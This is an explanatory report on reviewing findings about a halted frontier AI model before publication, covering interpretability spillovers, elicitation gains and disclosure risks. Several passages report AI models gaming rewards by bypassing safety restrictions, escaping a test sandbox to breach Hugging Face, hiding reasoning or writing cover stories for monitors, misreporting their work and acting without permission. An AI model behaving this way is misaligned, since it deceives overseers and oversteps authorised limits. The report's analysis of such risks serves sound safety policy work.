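# Reviewing research on a halted frontier AI model before it is published

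## What is a halted model, and what does it mean to review findings before publication?

A halted model is a trained or partly trained AI model whose developer has stopped both training and deploying it because it met a danger condition agreed in advance. Researchers may still want to study such a model to learn what makes it dangerous and how to correct it. In prepublication review, someone other than the authors checks the findings before release and can delay, edit or restrict them. The argument for review is that knowledge about a dangerous model may help other people build one. How much it would help depends a good deal on how developers make these models.

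### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer starts by pretraining a very large neural network, which is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training software runs the network through an enormous body of text and code, making small changes to the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is called the base model. Pretraining takes a lot of hardware. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, in its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

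A base model predicts text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into a usable product. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it passes a test, and so becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Mills (2026) describes a known side effect in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More capable models also get better at gaming the reward, for instance by bypassing a safety restriction when cheating scores higher.

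OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees post-training as bringing out what the large predictor can already do, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But post-training can still add much of a model's capability. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own measurements as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which would mean that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. If he is even roughly right, a developer could still make a model far stronger under a rule that froze only pretraining.

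### What a halt stops, and what a research exemption allows

In a capability-triggered halt, a government or a group of developers names a level of ability in advance, and when a model reaches that level, its training and deployment stop. Deployment should include the developer's own everyday use of the model, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. A spokesperson for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the company Hugging Face.

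Halting a model does not require deleting its weights. They can remain on the developer's computers, where anyone with access can start the model again. A research exemption is permission to keep running the model for safety purposes, under stated limits.

One reason to grant it is that a halt with no research may never end. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Reaching that milestone takes research. Some of that research may also need the dangerous model itself, because weaker models may lack the trait in question. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write out a cover story for the people monitoring them. Researchers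 can hardly test a fix for this on a model that does not do it. Other developers may also be close to building a model with the same trait, in which case they need to know about it.

The objection to a research exemption is that studying the model means running it, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. The exemption's limits therefore matter as much as the permission it grants. They would have to cover who may run the model, on what machines and for which experiments, and perhaps also what may be taken off site afterwards.

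### Three kinds of finding

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models and found that their refusal of harmful requests depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. A direction here is a pattern in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The models largely stopped refusing when the researchers erased this pattern, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. This result helps safety teams understand how fragile refusal is, but it also shows anyone with a copy of the weights how to remove it.

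Elicitation means using methods such as prompting, tools, extra computing time or fine-tuning to draw out the most a model can do. Evaluators need it because a model that fails a dangerous task when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions. Elicitation findings can also help developers build stronger models. One finding was that GPT-4 could make productive use of chain of thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps before answering. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says this led to modern reasoning models.

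Alignment research aims to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and to detect when it does not. OpenAI detected such a mismatch in September 2026, when it tested a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model showed more deception than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A finding about how to correct that lapse would identify its cause, or a change in training that removes it. Such a change could come at almost any stage of training, as OpenAI says its alignment improvements for the earlier GPT-6 Astra ranged from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

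A result from any of these fields is a capability-relevant finding if it would help someone build a more capable model, or an equally capable one more cheaply. A capability gain that comes from research done for safety is called a capability spillover (some researchers say "capabilities externality"). Capability-relevant findings may be hard to spot in advance. Pachocki remarks that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If so, a passing sentence in a safety paper could matter more than the paper's main result.

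### How prepublication review differs from other checks

Peer reviewers, the outside experts whom a journal consults, judge whether a result is correct, new and well supported, while a prepublication reviewer judges what a reader could do with it. A paper can therefore pass one review and fail the other. A peer reviewer might admire a flawless paper on how to double a halted model's performance, but a prepublication reviewer should worry about it. A sloppy paper with nothing usable in it would pass prepublication review.

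Project approval happens before a study begins, when an ethics board or safety committee reads the plan and decides whether researchers may carry it out. This can prevent a dangerous experiment, but the committee cannot judge results that don't exist yet, and frontier models have surprised their developers before. Free Press Journal reports Pachocki's point that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which stage of OpenAI's progress. A research exemption is a kind of project approval, so a study of a halted model could need both an exemption before it begins and a review of its findings before publication.

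The definition doesn't specify who the reviewer should be. A developer's own publications office would fit it, provided that the people reviewing the paper had not written it. But a company has commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold a finding, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had led to the decision.

### Nothing like this exists yet

As of the end of November 2026, there is no publicly known case of a binding halt on a frontier model, and no known regime for reviewing findings about one. Proposals include Pachocki's common limits and a draft international agreement by Scher and co-authors. Companies have their own danger thresholds, but a model can cross them and still go on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The model had reached the company's "critical" level of risk in cybersecurity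 and its "high" level in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also OpenAI's first public system at the "high" level for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

The nearest real case to a halt is OpenAI's decision, announced on September 28, 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off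 between persistence and asking permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at not giving up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI wants, but a persistent model may also keep going when it should ask.

Reuters wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Associated Press (2026) called it a delay. What happens to the base model matters more here than whether the release was cancelled or delayed. OpenAI planned to use the same base to create future GPT-6 models, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report relaying the Wall Street Journal. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the company was investigating what caused the regression while continuing to refine the underlying model.

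That is why this was a hold on release and not a halt. OpenAI kept one product off the market but continued developing the base model underneath it. It held the release because of a shortfall in alignment tests, not because the model had reached an agreed level of capability. OpenAI also set the bar, judged the result and could change its mind. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. Rojas notes that, by OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The sequence fits the reported plan for the base model, but it does not prove that GPT-6.2 was built on that model.

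OpenAI had also paused some training the week before, and the two decisions are easy to confuse. After an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable systems, along with any evaluation or running of them that involved tools, Digital Trends reports. This was closer to a halt in one respect, since training did stop. It went further than a halt with a research exemption would, because pausing evaluation must have stopped some safety work too. But the pause was a response to an incident, and OpenAI alone would decide when it had enough safeguards to resume. The company said the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa.

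Since then, reporters have turned to models the public has not seen. On November 24, Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some of her sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

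The claim that stronger internal models exist is fairly well supported. OpenAI's own published graph includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, as thezvi points out, and both companies have publicised mathematical results from unreleased systems. The claim that the models are "difficult, if not impossible" to control in tests is less well supported, because it comes from people whom readers cannot identify and who may disagree about what control would require. If the report is broadly right, the first model to meet a halt condition might well be one that no outsider has used, and the rest of the world could then learn only what its developer or a reviewer let through. According to Business Today's summary of the same report, one option under discussion is to give outsiders access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing the models' full capabilities.

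A finding about a halted model that helps other developers make their models safe may also help them make their models stronger. Suppose OpenAI worked out why GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its permissions as it grew more persistent. A rival who read the explanation could train an agent that respects its limits, but could also push persistence further than before, without the defect that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and end up with a more capable system. If OpenAI withheld the explanation, the rival might unknowingly release a model with the same defect. Pachocki faced a mild form of this problem when he published measurements of OpenAI's progress in pretraining. He conceded that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. He was weighing a risk to his own company, whereas much of the harm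 from a wrong decision about a halted model would fall on people outside the company.

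## Can interpretability findings help others build stronger models?

Interpretability findings can help others build stronger models, and in one well-documented case they did, although the gain was modest. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic explained how language models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. That December, a team led by Stanford researchers published a new network design that they had tested on exercises drawn from this explanation. Some large models now use related designs, though how much interpretability contributed to that is debatable.

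### From an explanation to a stronger model

The process starts with an explanation of which internal computation gives a model an ability. A designer turns that computation into a toy task, a tiny artificial exercise that a network can solve only if it can do the same kind of computation. The designer then trains small versions of several architectures (layouts of a network's parts, as opposed to its trained weights) on the task and drops the ones that fail. If an architecture passes, the designer trains a larger version on real text. If that version does well, other developers can copy the architecture.

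This approach is attractive because testing a new layout on a toy task costs very little, while training a full-size model to test it is very expensive. In the Stanford case, the test networks had two layers and learned from 5,000 short examples.

### Induction heads

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a circuit in which two of these heads work together.

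Suppose a text has mentioned Harry Potter, and the word "Harry" has just come up again. A head in an early layer has already marked every token with the token before it, so "Potter" carries a mark meaning "comes after Harry". A head in a later layer, the induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes "Potter" more likely as the next word. The circuit works even on random tokens, with nothing memorised about Potter, because it follows a general rule that if B came after A earlier, B is likely to follow A again.

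Induction heads may explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

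*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence from somewhat bigger models. When researchers switched off all the induction heads during an artificial prediction task, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

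Olsson and colleagues did their work to improve safety, hoping that understanding a model's internal structure would help researchers fix its current problems and anticipate those of stronger models.

### What H3 changed

Attention is expensive on long texts, because a transformer compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. A state space model avoids this by reading the text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size, which engineers call the state. At step *i* it combines the old state with the incoming token *u* to get a new state *x* and an output *y*:

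x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i  and  y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. In 2022 these models took little compute to run but predicted text less well than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a string of 30 tokens, and at the second appearance the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". Transformers solved both tasks, but existing state space models solved neither. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different places in the text.

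Their new layer, H3, supplies both by joining two state space models with multiplications:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Take the pair "a 3". When "3" arrives, the shift model, which holds the last few tokens, still has "a" in memory. The inner multiplication passes "3" to the diagonal model because "a" came just before it. The diagonal model stores "3" for the rest of the text, and when "a" appears again, multiplying by Q outputs the stored "3". This is close to the induction circuit, built from parts that need less compute, with the shift model replacing the head that marks each token with its predecessor.

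The results below come from two-layer networks on the toy tasks and from models with about 125 million parameters on real text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
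| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 cut the gap with the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached a perplexity of 19.6, beating the transformer. The team then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. Fu and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement), so H3 is hard to compare with other advances.

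The same data give some reasons to doubt that the toy tasks were decisive. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but predicted real text better. With two attention layers added, it reached 19.8, nearly as good as the H3 hybrid, even though it had failed the induction task almost completely without them. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore seems to come from mixing two kinds of layer, and only a little from the ability that the toy tasks measured. H3 without attention also did poorly on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With no examples in the prompt, the 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo.

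### What became of the test tasks

A year later, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the H3 paper, showed that a network could pass the toy tasks and still be bad at the skill they were supposed to measure. The team trained 17 language models and found that H3 and similar designs still trailed transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82% of the gap came from failures to recall something mentioned earlier in the text, even though only 6.4% of tokens required such recall. A 70-million-parameter transformer was better at it than a model twenty times its size built on Hyena, a successor to H3.

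The old tasks had been too easy. Each text had one question, at a fixed position, and a small vocabulary, whereas ordinary writing requires a model to recall information many times and at unpredictable places. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task that reflects these demands. They found the models' weakness by sorting their errors on ordinary text, which anyone can do without examining a network's internals.

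The next big step was *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). Dao had also been joint lead author on the H3 paper. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from the induction task and from selective copying, in which a model must repeat certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Their main change was to make B, C and the step size depend on the current token, which lets the model select what to keep in its state. H3 scored only 57.0% on selective copying, but the same architecture with the new selective layer scored 99.7%. On the induction task, Mamba trained on texts of 256 tokens and then made no mistakes on texts of more than a million. No other method worked on texts more than twice the training length.

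Mamba also did well on real language. Its 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% across standard tests. Pythia, a transformer, averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at more than twice the size. The H3 hybrid averaged 58.0%.

Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this. Selective copying, the task that exposed H3's weakness, had appeared in a 2019 paper under another name. Arora and colleagues trace the idea of associative recall back to 1969, and write that designers took it up because research on induction heads had linked it to in-context learning. So the main contribution of that research may have been to give designers a reason to care about a test that already existed. They might have adopted it anyway, perhaps later.

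*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers including NVIDIA and Tencent have since built layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a related design, into large hybrid models that match pure transformers and run much more efficiently. Transformers remain the industry standard. Mamba-2, the version of Mamba that spread, gave up some of the original's expressive power to train faster.

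Designers still look for an ability that a model lacks and build a layer to supply it. Many low-compute architectures cannot keep track of a changing quantity, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. Lahoti and colleagues addressed this by changing how the layer's state updates, and Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly, where Mamba-2 had done no better than guessing. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best version beat a transformer by an average of 2.2 percentage points across language tests, though other changes to the layer contributed to the gain. The weakness was known from studies of what such layers can compute in principle, so the method worked here without interpretability.

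Researchers still use the induction task. *Geometric SSM* (2025) compares a new architecture with Mamba on it, and on a harder version in which the trigger is a sequence of tokens. Interpretability researchers have also begun to study the architectures their field helped inspire. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs longer texts than a transformer to do so.

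### Should researchers publish such findings?

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares argues that researchers should keep their work private once it gives them an understanding that could significantly advance the frontier. He supports interpretability research and guesses that the field is not yet close to such insights. He concedes that keeping it private would slow the field's growth, and that openly published capability research is a much bigger problem. But he expects the field to find serious capability improvements before it becomes good enough to matter for safety, if it ever does. Researchers would therefore have to stop publishing openly before they find those improvements, ideally sharing results within a network of people committed to not using them to advance capabilities.

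One commenter on Soares's post goes further and says that effective alignment research is capability research almost by definition, because the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. Another compares interpretability to a debugger, which would help a developer with nearly any problem in a model. If a tool could find the cause of a model's deception during training, a developer could presumably also use it to find the cause of the model's mistakes in mathematics. This would be a more direct route to a stronger model than the one through H3, since it needs no new architecture.

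Critics of closure say that research on making models transparent has produced almost no capability spillover, and they ask for one state-of-the-art advance that it decisively shaped. H3 is the usual answer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, adds that the Hyena researchers thanked Olsson and colleagues, among others, for work without which theirs "would not have been possible". The post's author nevertheless doubted that H3 or Hyena would become the state of the art. One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no capability advance inspired by interpretability had persisted with scaling.

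That reply is harder to maintain now that large hybrids contain Mamba-2 layers. The critics could still say that interpretability did not decisively shape those layers, and the evidence above gives them some support. But even if no interpretability paper had caused harm so far, that would be weak evidence about the next one, because we would expect a long run of harmless papers whether or not a very harmful one is coming. The same commenter observes that very few attempts to add structure to neural networks survive scaling, so each case teaches us little, and one success, such as attention, could matter a great deal.

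Others in the 2023 debate would decide case by case. They would compare how much a finding helps alignment with how much it helps capability, publish widely if it could add little to capability, and otherwise show it to a few trusted people first. They would also ask what is likely to happen anyway if the finding stays private. They acknowledge that this approach is difficult because findings that help alignment more probably also help capability more.

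Some researchers propose replacing some of this judgement with measurement, by recording a model's general ability and safety scores before and after applying a safety method to see which improves. This seems sensible for a method, because a method changes the model, but it would have missed the capability gain from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues explained existing transformers without improving them, so their finding would have scored zero for capability gain, even though the gain came nine months later in a different architecture.

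A careful human reviewer might also have missed that the paper could help others build stronger models, because it was about transformers and the people who benefited from it were trying to replace them.

Choosing narrower research questions may be more promising than trying to predict how findings will be used. A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* prefers research aimed at a model's values, because they think open-ended exploration of a network tends to turn up whatever is easiest to use, which is mostly useful for capability. Another replies that targeted research helps only with problems people already know about. A halted model has at least one known problem, the danger that triggered the halt. A research exemption could limit interpretability work to that danger, though the explanation might still involve a generally useful ability.

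### When the model is stronger than any public one

Induction heads occur in ordinary transformers with more than one layer. Any competent laboratory could have found them in its own models, so withholding the paper that described them would probably only have delayed their discovery elsewhere. A halted model, however, might have an ability that no public model has. Outsiders could not look for the circuit behind that ability, so a published explanation would give them something they could otherwise get only by building such a model themselves.

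Suppose researchers discovered that a halted model keeps track of a task lasting weeks by using a simple operation that smaller models lack. A rival could write a toy task for that operation, test a hundred tiny networks on it and scale up the best, without access to the halted model. This screening could go ahead even if the halt also restricted large training runs, because it needs little computing power.

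Interpretability findings might also help rivals less than this. Explanations have so far become less certain as models have become larger, and a halted model would presumably be among the largest. An explanation can also show what a model computes without showing how training produced it. Transformers develop induction heads without any help from designers, and the finding was useful to Fu and colleagues because state space models did not develop them unaided. A rival whose own models would acquire the new ability with more training might learn little from an explanation of it. A rival who built a layer to pass a toy task might find that it performs worse than hoped on real text, as happened with H3.

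Reviewers could therefore ask whether each finding describes an operation that someone could test in their own small network. A finding that explains how the model compares each step with a stored plan might well qualify. A finding that activity in a particular direction in a particular layer indicates deception is much less useful to a rival who doesn't have the weights, although it could help someone who had stolen the weights evade monitoring.

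### What figures and tables can disclose

An interpretability paper can also reveal how big a model is, even if its argument contains nothing a rival could use. Researchers often plot a result for every layer or attention head, so readers can count the layers or heads. Olsson and colleagues published data from more than 50,000 experiments in which they switched off single heads. The 2026 study of Mamba plots its findings layer by layer for models of several sizes. Both studies used small or public models, so these details revealed nothing important.

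A rival could estimate a halted model's size from its number of layers, L, and the number of values that represent a token, *d*. In a standard transformer, each layer has four attention matrices with d² weights each and two larger matrices with 4d² each, so the model has about 12 × L × d² weights. The largest H3 hybrid, whose layers have matrices of the same sizes, has 32 layers and a *d* of 2,560. The formula gives 2.5 billion weights, close to the stated 2.7 billion. The estimate would be less accurate for models that divide their layers into many alternative parts and use only a few at a time, but even a rough figure could help a rival judge whether the developer had succeeded through sheer size or through a better method.

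Authors can hide most of this by giving positions as a fraction of the model's depth and by plotting only the heads that matter. Other researchers would then find the work harder to check, and authors could still reveal the depth by accident, for example by writing "layer 94 of 120" in a caption.

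## What do elicitation results and capability measurements give away?

A study of what a halted model can do may reveal that an ability exists, roughly how much effort it takes to reach, and the method that draws it out. Suppose researchers find that a halted model can break into a well-defended computer network if it makes 200 attempts and a second program picks the most promising one. A reviewer could remove the method by cutting the description of the second program, and obscure the effort by changing "200 attempts" to "many attempts". But no edit can hide that the model can break in once people know the main result.

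Knowing that another developer has succeeded helps a rival decide whether to spend a year on the same research direction, because it removes much of the worry that the work will lead nowhere. The announcement of a halt might be enough to remove that worry. If the danger condition is public, anyone who hears that a model has met it learns that a model with that ability exists. The developer could hide this only by hiding the reason for the halt, which would make it hard for other developers to judge whether the halt was justified.

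Methods and costs are easier to protect. They are worth protecting if they would save a rival enough work, which researchers can roughly measure.

### Measuring what a method is worth

Ten-point gains on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare methods across tests, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's benefit into training compute. The paper calls the result the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

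Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C. Apply the method and record the model's score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the method. The gain is the ratio of the two:

CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 therefore means that the method improves the score as much as five times the training compute would.

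Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, and often they could give only a lower bound on a gain. For instance, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

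| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agents that divide up a task and learn from mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
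| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the methods studied had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The compute used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. A method that costs 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, so many more people can afford to improve a frontier model than can train one.

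These figures are rough, and a large gain on one test may mean little elsewhere. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Many methods also work only on large enough models. This could limit the harm from publishing a method that works on a halted model, because rivals with weaker models might get little out of it.

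A halted model's answers could help rivals even if the paper described no method. In the last row of the table, the smaller model is trained on the larger model's explanations. A few sample answers in an appendix probably wouldn't be enough for this, but a team that released every answer so that others could check its scoring might give away a useful training set.

### One model, two scores

The models in the 2023 study are now several generations old. A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives GPT-6 Astra a best score of 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

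The set-ups differed in their harness, the software around a model that manages its tools and memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of dropping parts of them.

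These features mattered more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, far above its best score on the standard harness, which it reached at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. We can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain from these scores without knowing how much more training Astra would have needed to reach 99.9% on the standard harness.

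OpenAI had published the method before Astra came out. On July 29, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Enabling two settings fixed both problems and raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Any developer can use these features, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

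Sol's improvement gives some idea of what a rival could gain from a method alone. Its score nearly tripled but stayed far below Astra's with the same features, though the comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games. A developer with a model like Sol would still have needed a much better model to match Astra, while a thief with Astra's weights would have needed only a suitable harness.

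The account of how Astra played may be more useful to a rival than the score. ARC Prize says Astra wrote itself notes in a compact, algebra-like shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving patrols. A rival could reward its own models for taking similar notes or building similar tools.

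Leaving out such details can also mislead readers. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. If a reviewer removed the harness details from a paper about a halted model, readers could easily make the same mistake and would have no way to discover it.

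The choice of harness could determine whether a model is halted. With a danger threshold of 80% on a test like this one, Astra would have been halted if tested with the adapter but not with the standard harness. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for this reason. Developers would take protective measures while a model's capabilities are still well below the level they consider dangerous, in case someone later finds a method that raises them to that level.

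### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Developers can also measure a base model before anyone tries to draw out its abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, Pachocki disclosed such measurements for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Frontier developers usually treat these numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

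The essay uses log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

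log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's test text was a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The middle column below shows each value as a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI links to it |
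|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | "transformative" abilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50 to 51% | unknown |

Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

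Pachocki wants developers to base the common limits he proposes partly on this measure. Progress in mathematics gave him a sense of urgency that outweighed his concern about competitors. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the model at about 0.76 suddenly began to solve important ones. He thinks AI could bring a similar rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

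### What a rival could do with the numbers

Most clearly, a rival could learn that pretraining still improves models. Raschka welcomes the chart as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that progress in pretraining has not levelled off. A developer that had put most of its money into post-training might reconsider. Rivals could also get an idea of what to test from the essay, since a developer with a similarly strong base model could start giving it open mathematical problems.

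A rival can't learn how to build the model from the numbers alone. OpenAI attributes its rapid improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, but doesn't give the architecture, the training data or the amount of compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart of this improvement plotted against training compute. That would reveal much more, because a rival could work out how much compute OpenAI needs for each improvement and whether the rival's own methods are more efficient.

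Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, can already make part of this comparison because it has OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, responded to the essay by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's own base model, MAI-Base-2. He put it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In October he had told employees that MAI-Base-2 beat that OpenAI model after training with a quarter of the compute, which would make Microsoft's training about four times as efficient, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider. Outsiders can't check the compute figure, and Suleyman's public claim in November was more modest than his private one.

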